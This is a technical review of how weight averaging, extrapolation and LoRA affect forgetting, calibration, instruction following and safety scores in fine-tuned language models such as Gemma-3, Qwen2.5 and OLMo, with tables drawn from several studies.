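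Two equally good networks can have a high barrier between them. One example is a network with one input x and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by a weight and turns negative results into zero. The input weights are 1 and −1, and the output is the first unit's value minus the second's. This network returns x unchanged, since an input of 3 gives 3 − 0 and an input of −3 gives 0 − 3. Swapping the two units, along with all their weights, doesn't change what the network does. But averaging the original and swapped networks makes every weight zero, so the output is always zero.

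Averages of separately trained networks are usually useless because the networks tend to have their units in unrelated orders. A fine-tuned model inherits its order from the earlier model, which probably helped the two versions of CLIP average well. Hu and colleagues assume linear mode connectivity when they explain why their averages are better calibrated, but a shared starting point only makes a low loss barrier between the models likely, and enough further training could still raise it.

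### Three attempts with code and reasoning models

Harmon and colleagues expected averaging to reduce forgetting, and write that they were surprised when it mostly didn't. They averaged each of three models with the model it was trained from. Two of them, OpenThinker-7B and OpenThinker3-7B, were made by further training the assistant Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in step-by-step reasoning, on a much larger scale for OpenThinker3. The third, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, was made by continuing to pretrain the base model Qwen2.5-7B on a very large amount of code.

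The table gives the share of test questions each model answered correctly, adjusted for guessing, with the paper's coefficients converted to the α used here. The two OpenThinker rows come from MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam that preceded MMLU-Pro, and the third row comes from a wider set of tests. Some entries are ranges because the paper's scores for the same model vary between comparisons.

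| Fine-tuned model | Earlier model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.8 | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 66.1% | 67.3% | 62.6% | 60.0% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 63.8–67.8% | 31.7% | 24.9% | 63.8–66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | about 60% | 53.9% | 56.0% | about 58% |

With OpenThinker-7B, averaging worked about as well as its advocates would expect. Both averages scored higher than linear interpolation between the parents' scores would predict (64.9% and 61.2%), and the one at α = 0.2 slightly beat both parents. But the test didn't include the competition mathematics that OpenThinker had trained for. An average weighted 80% toward the original assistant may have kept little of the new reasoning skill, so this result doesn't place it on a learning–forgetting frontier.

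Mixing in only 20% of the earlier model cut OpenThinker3's score from about two thirds to a quarter. Harmon and colleagues read the answers and found that the averaged model kept repeating words, phrases or strings of numbers, typically without giving a final answer. Unlike ordinary forgetting, in which a model loses some subjects and keeps others, the damage appeared in every subject, as one would expect if the averaged weights supported neither original model's behaviour.

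The coder result is harder to interpret. Both averages in the table scored a little below both parents, and spherical averages did worse, at about 46% and 50%. However, the appendix seems to compare them with the wrong models. In seven of eight shared categories, its scores for the base model match the paper's scores elsewhere for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and its scores for the coder match those of the instruction-tuned version just as often. The table above therefore takes the parents' scores from other parts of the paper. If Harmon and colleagues averaged the coder with its instruction-tuned version, the parents scored 58% and 54%, and the linear averages were hardly a failure. Of the three cases, only OpenThinker3 is clear.

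### Does distance explain the failures?

One of Harmon and colleagues' two conjectures is that they merged only two checkpoints, while earlier studies often merged eight or more. This seems unlikely to be the reason, because Lin and colleagues and Hu and colleagues also averaged two models at a time. Studies that merge eight or more mostly combine fine-tuned models with each other, which serves a different purpose.

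The other conjecture is that the weights had moved too far. To test it, Harmon and colleagues divided the length of the update Δ by the length of the earlier model's weights. Averaging worked for s1.1, a model with light reasoning training, where the ratio was only 0.6%, and for OpenThinker, where it was 1.8%. It failed for OpenThinker3, at just over 20%, and for the coder, at 87%.

This fits the conjecture, but four models are too few to establish it, and nobody knows what happens between 2% and 20%. A larger distance also didn't mean a worse failure. The coder had moved four times as far as OpenThinker3, relative to its starting point, but lost only a few points, while OpenThinker3 lost more than thirty.

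How the models answered may explain that. Harmon and colleagues tested base models on MMLU with worked examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, so a model only had to produce a letter. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens first, and each one depends on those before it. If averaging gave a model a 0.1% chance of making an unrecoverable error at each token, the model would avoid such errors in 99.9% of one-token answers but in less than 1% of 5,000-token answers. The same damage to the weights could therefore barely lower scores on a test with one-token answers but severely lower them on a test that requires long reasoning.

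Alignment usually moves a model's weights much less than training on trillions of tokens of code does. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng et al., 2025) starts from the observation that preference training typically makes only small changes to the weights. This difference would explain why averaging worked for a short RLHF stage and failed after long specialised training. But Hu and colleagues' averages span whole alignment pipelines, and the team doesn't report how far those pipelines moved the weights. A developer can easily compute the ratio from two sets of weights before averaging them, although no one has established a safe limit.

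Reasoning training doesn't rule averaging out. *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained on their own generated reasoning, which can cause collapse over repeated rounds. The paper reports that merging during this process reduced the collapse and improved reasoning more generally. Together with the results for OpenThinker-7B and s1.1, this suggests that the amount of training matters more than whether it teaches reasoning.

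### How often merging helps

The number of checkpoints matters when combining several fine-tuned models. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) collected 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models with three to eight billion weights. Nobody had chosen these versions to fit together, and some had conflicting objectives. Hitit and colleagues merged random subsets of them with six methods and tested the results on 16 benchmarks.

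Only a quarter of the individual versions scored higher on average than the model they came from. Task Arithmetic, the oldest and simplest of the methods, adds the scaled updates together. Its merges beat the starting model in 49% of combinations with two versions, 88% with four, and all of them with six or more, but the average gain reached only about 1%. In three of the four families, merges of four or more versions usually also beat the best individual version. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where one version was unusually strong and no merge of four or more matched it.

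TIES, which is meant to remove conflicts between updates, improved on the starting model fairly often but by much less, about 0.1% to 0.2% on average. Two newer methods, TSV-Merge and Iso-C, rework the singular values and directions of the updates before combining them. Both got worse as the number of versions grew. With all 12 versions, neither beat the starting model in any family, and Iso-C scored 5.4% lower on average.

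Hitit and colleagues also measured the distance between each merged model and its starting model. It was generally below 50 for Task Arithmetic and TIES, but often between 100 and 300, and sometimes higher, for TSV-Merge and Iso-C. They take this as evidence that merging fails when it moves the weights out of the starting model's low-loss region. The result is useful support for Harmon and colleagues' conjecture, since all the methods merged the same fine-tuned models. But the methods move the weights in different directions as well as by different distances. Iso-C, for instance, makes all singular values of the combined update equal, which amplifies changes that training had kept small.

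None of this directly tests averaging with an earlier model. The benchmarks also measured accuracy without the chat format that assistants normally use, so a merged model could score well by staying close to a knowledgeable starting model, even if it followed instructions badly.

### Going past the fine-tuned model

When Hu and colleagues raised α above 1 for Gemma-3-12B, the skills that alignment had added collapsed along with factual accuracy, and calibration worsened. The IFEval score was 77.1% at α = 1, 75.4% at 1.1, 58.8% at 1.5 and 10.3% at 2. The score on hard competition mathematics fell from 55.8% to 55.1%, 33.9% and 0.6% at the same values of α.

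Zheng and colleagues found the opposite with ExPO, a method that takes a model partway through preference training and amplifies its update from the instruction-tuned checkpoint. With ExPO, a DPO model trained for only 20% of the usual steps outperformed the fully trained one. ExPO also improved existing open models with 1.8 to 70 billion weights on the chat tests AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench.

The two results are compatible if they concern different stages of training. ExPO relies on a first-order approximation in which the training objective is still improving along Δ when training stops, so a further step in that direction improves it again. In the quadratic model, a run that has covered half the distance to its target would reach it at α = 2. A run that has already reached its target would overshoot, and at α = 1.5 it would keep only 75% of its gain and have 2.25 times the forgetting.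 The finished Gemma assistant looks like the second case. Adding even a tenth of a whole pipeline's Δ may also be a larger step than ExPO takes.

*Extrapolation Merging* (2025) reports gains from extrapolating at the supervised stage as well, with the base model as the earlier model, so starting from a base model doesn't by itself make extrapolation fail. Better scores on chat tests don't rule out more forgetting, because AlpacaEval and MT-Bench aren't designed to detect lost knowledge or poor calibration. If the quadratic model is roughly right, any α above 1 increases forgetting.

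Chat scores can miss damage that merging does to a model's text. In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) tested merging as a way to fit models to different human preferences, using sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights and three methods (Task Arithmetic, TIES and a combination of DARE and TIES), with both interpolation and extrapolation. They found that merging could cause localised text degeneration, a breakdown in parts of what a model writes, even when its overall performance seemed to improve.

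This finding extends the concern about OpenThinker3 to alignment and to much larger models. OpenThinker3's collapse was so complete that any benchmark would reveal it. Damage limited to a small share of answers is harder to catch, because the average score can rise even when those answers are unusable. Multiple-choice tests, which provide most of the evidence that averaged models can outperform both parents, barely test for this kind of damage. Reading a sample of an averaged model's long answers is an easy precaution.

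### How much instruction following is lost

Averaging with a base model makes an assistant less reliable at following instructions, and the size of the drop varies greatly between models. The table gives Hu and colleagues' IFEval scores. The last column shows how much of the improvement from alignment remained when the base model made up a tenth of the average.

| Model | Base | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | Instruction-tuned | Gain kept at α = 0.9 |
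|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 20.9% | 35.5% | 60.8% | 70.4% | 81% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.4% | 47.5% | 76.2% | 77.1% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.3% | 51.9% | 77.6% | 80.6% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 41.2% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.9% | 39.4% | 48.2% | 58.0% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4% | 51.4% | 56.8% | 71.4% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 23.7% | 39.2% | 73.0% | 48% |

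In the quadratic model, an average keeps 99% of the gain at α = 0.9 and 75% at α = 0.5. Only Gemma-3-12B comes close to the first figure, and no model comes close to the second. A straight line between the two parent models would keep 90% and 50%, and most of these scores fall below it. On this test, then, sending each request at random to one of the parents would often follow more instructions than averaging them.

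Whether averaging is worthwhile therefore depends on the model. At α = 0.9, Gemma-3-12B gained 1.6 points on MMLU-Pro and lowered its calibration error from 0.53 to 0.43, while losing less than one point on IFEval. At α = 0.4, where it did best on MMLU-Pro, it scored only 40.7% on IFEval. Llama-3.1-8B recovered nearly all its calibration at α = 0.9 but lost almost half of its ability to follow explicit instructions. An α recommended for one model family could do a lot of harm in another.

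Some of these losses may come from how the models were prompted rather than from their weights. For Qwen2.5-7B at α = 0.8, linear averaging gave 36.4% on IFEval and spherical averaging gave 58.0%, although the two scored within 0.2 points of each other on MMLU-Pro. Linear averaging also did better at α = 0.5 than at 0.8. The two methods produce almost the same weights when the models being averaged are close together, so such a gap is suspicious. Perhaps the averaged models are very sensitive to prompt format, or the settings differed between runs. In either case, the general decline is more reliable than the exact scores.

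### Toxicity and hazardous knowledge

Hu and colleagues also ran two safety tests on averages of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. ToxiGen tests how a model handles toxic statements, and a higher score is safer. WMDP tests for hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, and a lower score is safer.

| α | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
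| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Most of the loss on ToxiGen happened in the first tenth of the way back to the base model. At α = 0.9, Gemma had lost about two thirds of its improvement from alignment, and Qwen had lost all of it. The same Gemma average still kept 98% of its gain in instruction following, so a developer who checked only IFEval would conclude that it was almost as well aligned as the original assistant.

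It is less clear that these averages would write more toxic text. ToxiGen began as a dataset for detecting hate speech, and in the standard version included in Hu and colleagues' testing software, the model judges whether a statement is hateful. If they used that version, the score measures how well the model recognizes toxic statements. Gemma's almost constant 43% from α = 0 to α = 0.5 might then mean only that it gave every statement the same answer.

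Scores on hazardous knowledge barely moved, which Hu and colleagues read as a sign that averaging doesn't release dangerous abilities. But all the Gemma averages and most of the Qwen ones scored slightly above both parents, by up to about two points. This is probably the same effect that raised their accuracy on MMLU-Pro, since an average that is better at answering difficult questions will tend to be better at answering dangerous ones.

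Hu and colleagues argue that averaging the base model with the assistant adds no new risk, because the average is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Their own results don't quite show that every average is at least as safe, since all nine Qwen averages scored below the base model on ToxiGen, though only by one to two and a half points. A more serious problem is that a base model is awkward to use for harm because it doesn't reliably follow instructions. An average that follows instructions but has lost its refusals could be more useful to a malicious person than either the base model or the assistant. The argument also doesn't help a company whose customers expect the averaged model to behave like the assistant. Hu and colleagues themselves warn that any such model needs thorough safety testing before use.

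### Why a good win rate can hide lost refusals

Much of the case for averaging relies on reward or win rate, which are averaged over many prompts, few of them harmful. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, including 20 harmful ones. The aligned model refuses 19 of those 20, and the averaged model refuses 10. Even if every lost refusal counts as a lost comparison, the win rate falls by only 0.9 percentage points, and ten better answers to ordinary questions would outweigh that. A judge that mainly rewards helpfulness might even score some of the harmful answers above refusals.

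Refusals therefore need a separate test that counts how many harmful requests the model carries out. Hu and colleagues didn't run one, since ToxiGen and WMDP measure other things. Lin and colleagues trained on prompts about both helpfulness and harmlessness, but a single reward score can't show which of the two averaging preserved.

The risk also depends on the choice of earlier model. Let Δ₁ be the update from instruction tuning and Δ₂ the update from later preference training. The two kinds of average are then:

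averaging with the base model: base + α(Δ₁ + Δ₂)

averaging with the instruction-tuned model: base + Δ₁ + αΔ₂

Averaging an aligned model with its pretrained base weakens everything that alignment did, while averaging it with the instruction-tuned model weakens only the effects of later training. If the model learned to refuse during instruction tuning, the instruction-tuned and final models both refuse, and their average probably will too. When a company fine-tunes a finished assistant on its own data, averaging the result with the original assistant may even restore refusals that the fine-tuning eroded.

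This protection is limited by how good the earlier model is. Lin and colleagues' earlier model was trained on ordinary ShareGPT conversations, and only the later RLHF stage targeted harmlessness. Many of the final model's refusals were therefore probably in Δ₂, where averaging would weaken them.

Merging in other people's models also risks importing their misalignment. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that popular methods for merging expert models transfer it along with expertise, so one badly aligned model can misalign the merged model. They propose generating examples of safe behaviour and using them, with examples from each expert's field, to guide the merge. A developer averaging just two models could do something similar by choosing α using both a refusal test and a knowledge benchmark.

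## Whether the remedies help small models most

Averaging with a base model reduced instruction following far more in some assistants than in others, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model tested, lost the largest share. In theory, though, small models should benefit most from averaging and LoRA, because they have fewer weights and so less spare capacity for storing what they learn. Alignment fine-tuning would therefore overwrite more of their earlier abilities, and a remedy that limits overwriting would preserve more.

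The best-known studies can't test this argument, because they didn't vary size within one model family. Lin and colleagues did most of their work on a model with three billion weights, and Biderman and colleagues used one with seven billion. Thede and colleagues measured forgetting in models of very different sizes, but tried merging and LoRA only on those with 8 to 14 billion weights.

### How much room alignment needs

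Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested the idea of spare capacity directly. They pretrained small models of several sizes on English text until all had the same loss, then fine-tuned them on Spanish text towards a fixed target loss. The larger models forgot less English. With a strong penalty on changes to their English predictions, the smaller models failed to reach the Spanish target within 100 passes through the data. However, the smaller models had also seen more tokens per weight, because a small model needs more text to reach a given loss.

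Learning a second language probably also takes much more room than learning to be a helpful assistant. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, or 2 to 4 billion bits for a model with a billion weights. Suppose the alignment data contains 100 million tokens and the model has to store one bit about each. Even if the model were already full, this would displace only 2.5% to 5% of its contents. In a full model with 70 billion weights, it would displace less than 0.1%. Reinforcement learning needs even less room. The run that Thinking Machines used as an example provides about 320,000 bits, which is under 0.02% of the smaller model's capacity.

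So a small model has less room, but alignment rarely needs much of it, and most forgetting seems avoidable. In another experiment, Marek and colleagues pretrained models of different sizes on educational web pages, then fine-tuned them on mathematics until they reached a fixed loss. Larger models again forgot less. But penalizing changes in the models' predictions on the pretraining text removed most of the forgetting and made much more difference than size did. If lack of room had forced the models to forget, they could not have kept their old predictions and still reached the target loss.

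*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) supports this with results from a larger model. It repeated its supervised fine-tuning experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, whose extra capacity did not prevent severe forgetting under some training settings. Other settings gave similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting.

### Do small models forget more?

Small models might still forget more for some other reason, and Harmon and colleagues found that they usually do. The table shows the share of test questions whose answers went from right to wrong, corrected for guessing. The figure in brackets is this share divided by the most the model could have forgotten.

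| Training | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, instruction tuning | 8.5% (17%) | 8.2% (14%) | 8.0% (11%) | 6.7% (9%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, instruction tuning | 13.0% (27%) | 10.9% (19%) | 8.9% (13%) | 8.4% (12%) |
| Qwen2.5, further pretraining on code | 6.8% (13%) | 7.6% (13%) | 8.0% (11%) | 6.4% (9%) |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, light reasoning training | not tested | 7.7% (12%) | 5.3% (7%) | 3.9% (5%) |

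The bracketed figures fall more steadily with model size than the others because larger models knew more to begin with. After further pretraining on code, the share of all questions forgotten shows no steady trend with size, but the 32B model still lost a smaller part of what it knew than the 3B model did.

Some of this trend comes from lucky guesses, because the correction for guessing is too small and small models guess more often. If every question had four options, an unchanged model as accurate as the 3B base model would still appear to forget about 4.7% of questions after the correction, and one as accurate as the 32B base model about 3.8%. That difference accounts for half of the decline in the first row but only about a fifth of the decline in the second and fourth rows, so model size probably has a real effect too.

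The category that Harmon and colleagues call knowledge, which also includes reading comprehension and counting objects, is an exception to the pattern in the totals. In that category, instruction tuning made the 3B model forget 6.8% of questions, the 14B model 23.4% and the 32B model 15.3%. Small models also gained more correct answers than large ones, with 10.5% of all questions going from wrong to right at 3B and 8.2% at 32B. The net improvement was one to three points at every size, with no clear trend, so average scores don't show how much more the small model's answers changed.

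Thede and colleagues found that size had no consistent effect on forgetting in models with 4 to 80 billion weights. Smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources correctly. Losses in mathematics, in keeping to an output format and in covering everything a good answer should include were concentrated in the small and medium models. But size made no consistent difference to losses in reasoning, multilingual ability, instruction following or the refusal of unsafe requests, and the model family often mattered more than size.

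Their range of sizes may be narrower than it looks. The 80-billion-weight Qwen model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its weights, about 3.3 billion, for each token. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned this model and two others of the same design on companies' own tasks. The loss these models reached was closest to that of an ordinary model whose size was the geometric mean of their active and total weights. By that rule, the 80B model counts as about 16B, not much larger than the medium models. But the rule describes how well a model learns and may not apply to forgetting.

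Fine-tuning for translation gives a clearer result. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B forgot substantially less than Qwen2.5-0.5B on language pairs missing from the fine-tuning data. The 0.5B model is far smaller than any that Harmon and colleagues or Thede and colleagues tested, so the effect of size may be strongest among the smallest models.

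The evidence on confidence and variety comes from alignment fine-tuning itself. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) treats the alignment tax as the part of the uncertainty gap between models and writers that alignment adds. Within model families, the tax shrank as models grew, at least when measured by the probabilities models assign to text, while the gap for base models hardly changed.

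Calibration error seems to follow the same pattern in Hu and colleagues' Gemma-3 assistants, falling steadily from 0.66 at 1B to 0.48 at 27B. If a model is overconfident throughout, its calibration error is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the error to the accuracy gives the average confidence. This comes to about 94% at 4B, 93% at 12B and 96% at 27B. The larger models had lower errors because they were right more often, while their confidence stayed about the same. In Qwen2.5, the same sum gives 61% at 1.5B and 88% at 7B, so confidence rose with size.

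### The smallest models have little to lose

Forgetting can barely lower Gemma-3-1B's score on MMLU-Pro, because the base model scores only just above chance. Larger models start with higher scores, which can fall much more. If a model forgets a tenth of what it knows and guesses instead, its accuracy falls by a tenth of the gap between its original score and 10%, the score for pure guessing. The table applies this calculation to the Gemma-3 base models, assuming every question has ten options.

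| Base model | Accuracy | Most it could forget | Fall in accuracy if it forgot a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 1.3% | 0.1 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 19.9% | 1.8 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 36.0% | 3.2 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 43.8% | 3.9 points |

With about 12,000 questions, chance alone moves a score near 11% by roughly 0.3 points, so nobody could detect the 1B model's loss, though the same amount of forgetting would be obvious in the 27B model.

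Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.0 points in the 1B Gemma model and 1.9 in the 4B model, but lowered it in the 12B and 27B models. Perhaps only the large models forgot anything. Alternatively, alignment may have made all four models better at taking the test while erasing some knowledge from each, with accuracy falling only in the models that had enough knowledge to lose. The 1B model's improvement suggests that it knew more than its base score reflected, so even its ceiling of 1.3% is probably too low.

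Floor effects like this might explain some of the disagreement between older studies. Harmon and colleagues cite work by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting increased with model size from one to seven billion weights. If the smallest models scored near chance before fine-tuning, they could not have shown much forgetting. Testing small models on questions they can mostly answer would avoid the problem.

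### What averaging gains at different sizes

Hu and colleagues conclude that averaging works better in larger models, which is the opposite of what the capacity argument implies. On MMLU-Pro, the best weight-averaged Gemma-3-4B model beat the instruction-tuned model by less than a point, compared with more than four points at 12B and 27B.

Part of the difference arises because the larger models had lost accuracy that averaging could restore. Restored accuracy alone can't explain a gain over the better of the two original models, so the table shows any such gain separately. All figures are in percentage points.

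| Model | Accuracy lost in alignment | Gain over the instruction-tuned model | Gain over the better original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | none | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.5 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.6 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | none | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Restored accuracy accounts for more than half of the gain at 12B and about two fifths at 27B. The remaining gain in Gemma still grows with model size, though less steeply. In Qwen it peaks at 3B, and the Llama model gains nothing, although it is larger than any of the Qwen models. On this test, the trend Hu and colleagues describe appears only in Gemma.

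Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, supports their claim better. The best average of Gemma-3-4B scored 1.1 points below the instruction-tuned model, while the best average of the 27B model scored 0.3 points above it. In Qwen the gain rose from 0.2 points at 1.5B to 1.4 at 3B and 1.8 at 7B. The differences are small, but larger models benefited more from averaging in both families.

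A remedy can be judged by the number of points it restores or by the share of the loss it restores. If a small model loses 10 points and a remedy restores 5, while a large model loses 4 and the remedy restores 3, the small model regains more points but the large one recovers a greater share of its loss. MMLU-Pro accuracy is unsuitable for comparing shares because several models had no net loss to recover. Every model lost calibration, so the next table shows how much of that loss averaging at α = 0.5 reversed. It also shows how much of the improvement from alignment remained after averaging on IFEval (the test of following explicit instructions) and on hard competition mathematics.

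| Model | Fall in calibration error | Share of calibration damage undone | IFEval gain kept | Mathematics gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.37 | 60% | 29% | 47% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.27 | 53% | 49% | 68% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.26 | 59% | 52% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.22 | 79% | 11% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.35 | 82% | 50% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 78% | 52% | 23% |

Within each model family, averaging undid a similar share of the calibration damage at every size. Calibration error fell most in the smallest Gemma model, as expected from the capacity argument, but only because that model's error was higher to begin with. Among the Qwen models, the error fell least in the smallest.

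For the same improvement in calibration, averaging makes smaller models lose more of what they learned in alignment. In both families, the smallest model kept the least and the largest kept the most. The biggest difference is between the smallest model and the next one up, and with only three sizes per family, the exact slope means little. Still, the two tests show the same pattern, and the mathematics scores make it less likely that IFEval's sensitivity to prompts explains it.

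The cause is unclear. Perhaps alignment moves a small model's weights further relative to their size, which would make the halfway point worse. Hu and colleagues don't report these distances, but anyone could calculate them from the released weights.

They also argue that a good α is easier to find in larger models, since the best value for Gemma settles at around 0.4 to 0.5. All nine averages beat the instruction-tuned Gemma model on MMLU-Pro at 12B and 27B, but only five did at 4B, so a poorly chosen α could make the 4B model worse than not averaging at all. Qwen doesn't show the same pattern. All nine averages beat the instruction-tuned model at 1.5B and 7B, and eight did at 3B, with the best α between 0.7 and 0.9. Developers of small models therefore have good reason to test several values, but 0.5 may not be the best value for a large model from another family.

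### LoRA at different sizes

No study appears to have compared forgetting under LoRA and full fine-tuning across a range of model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) covers several sizes but only full fine-tuning, and leaves methods such as LoRA to later work.

O'Neill and colleagues came closest to testing this. They compared how well LoRA and full fine-tuning learned in models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, using rank 64 throughout. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The average gap in loss shrank from 0.008 at 0.6B to 0.003 at 32B, so LoRA fell slightly further behind in small models. Learning less could also make it forget less there, without improving the learning–forgetting frontier.

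O'Neill and colleagues measured forgetting at fewer model sizes. They tracked IFEval scores while training two models with eight billion weights for up to eight passes through the data. In the worst case, the score under full fine-tuning fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight. LoRA and full fine-tuning reduced instruction following by similar amounts. They also trained a model with 1.7 billion weights, but apparently with only one of the two methods, so those results can't show whether LoRA protects small models better.

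Studies of single small models give conflicting answers:

| Model | What happened under LoRA, compared with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| A 205-million-weight model, trained on mathematics | Learned less and forgot more |
| GPT-2, a model design from 2019 | Generally had a worse learning–forgetting frontier |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, taught new facts | Learned and forgot about as much |
| BERT-base, trained on several tasks in a row | Forgot far less but ended with lower accuracy |

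The first result comes from Marek and colleagues, who used the same low learning rate for every method. This probably put LoRA at a disadvantage, since it usually needs a much higher rate.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) varied the learning rate in its GPT-2 experiments. At the rate where each method learned best, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning, as Biderman and colleagues had found. With lower rates included, there was always a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that learned more and forgot less than LoRA. Sceptics have asked for this comparison, but GPT-2 is small and old, and the training was not alignment.

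The Qwen result comes from *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026). Across four sets of questions, the model learned almost the same number of new answers with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. It forgot 705 old answers with LoRA and 703 with full fine-tuning. The paper applied LoRA only to the attention layers, so a different set-up might have done better or worse.

The strongest result in LoRA's favour is from *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026). Over five runs, average forgetting in BERT-base, a small text-classification model, was 19.9% under full fine-tuning and 0.6% under LoRA. But final accuracy across the tasks was 64.5% under full fine-tuning and 59.5% under LoRA, so LoRA learned the tasks less well. Shuttleworth and colleagues, however, found that LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning in RoBERTa-base.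 The two models are similar in size and design, so the disagreement must come mostly from how the experiments were run.

LoRA also complicates comparisons between model sizes, because a fixed rank restricts a small model less than a large one. A rank-64 update can use one sixteenth of the available directions in a square matrix with 1,024 rows, but only one sixty-fourth in one with 4,096 rows. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, rank-64 LoRA trained a number of weights equal to 4.4% of those in the 4B model and 3.1% of those in the 8B model. If LoRA at a fixed rank protected large models better, the tighter restriction could be the reason. *Forget About It* (2025) kept the rank constant across sizes and acknowledges that its experiments therefore don't isolate the effect of scale.

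A fair test would raise the rank in proportion to the width of the matrices and compare whole frontiers for both methods. Choosing learning rates for LoRA should be fairly easy, since O'Neill and colleagues found that 0.001 worked best for models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Tripling that rate made training unstable, mainly in the larger models.

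## Whether the remedies help heavily pretrained models most

Developers often train small models on more text for their size than large ones, so an apparent effect of size may be an effect of long pretraining. Dividing the number of pretraining tokens by the number of weights separates the two. The compute-optimal ratio gives the lowest pretraining loss for a fixed amount of computation. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that puts this ratio at about 20 tokens per weight. Developers now go far beyond it because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one, and the resulting models are called heavily pretrained, or overtrained.

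| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 trillion | about 260 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 1 trillion | about 330 |
| OLMo-7B | 3 trillion | about 430 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| OLMo-1B, earlier checkpoint | 2.3 trillion | about 2,300 |
| OLMo-1B, later checkpoint | 3 trillion | about 3,000 |

If longer pretraining makes a model forget more for a given change in its weights, a remedy that limits the change should prevent more forgetting in heavily pretrained models. There is good evidence that this sensitivity grows during pretraining, though researchers disagree about why. We mostly have to infer whether averaging and LoRA therefore help these models more. The best-known experiments provide little evidence, because Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B, the models with the two lowest ratios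 in the table.

### Better base models, worse assistants

OLMo-1B is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned several of these checkpoints on the preferred answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations. They tried seven learning rates for each checkpoint and kept the rate that gave the best AlpacaEval score.

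The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but the assistants fine-tuned from it did not. The assistant fine-tuned from the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, and 2% worse on the science questions in ARC, than the one from 2.3 trillion. Overall, it performed about as well as an assistant fine-tuned from the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, and they also saw it with a second instruction dataset. When they taught the model to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving the new skill but made the model forget more.

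A seven-billion-weight model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens showed no decline like OLMo-1B's. This doesn't show that size protects a model, because OLMo-1B passed the larger model's ratio of 430 tokens per weight after only 430 billion tokens, long before its own decline began. The larger model would need about 16 trillion tokens to reach 2,300 per weight. The appendix lists one checkpoint at 3.9 trillion tokens, or about 560 per weight.

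The decline in OLMo-1B was small and came from a single pretraining run. The learning rate also fell during that run, so later checkpoints differed from earlier ones in more than token count.

### Equal changes do more damage

To remove the difference in final learning rates, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models with 15, 30 and 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Each model's own schedule lowered the learning rate to zero by the end. The 30-million-weight model's training ranged from about 130 to 4,300 tokens per weight.

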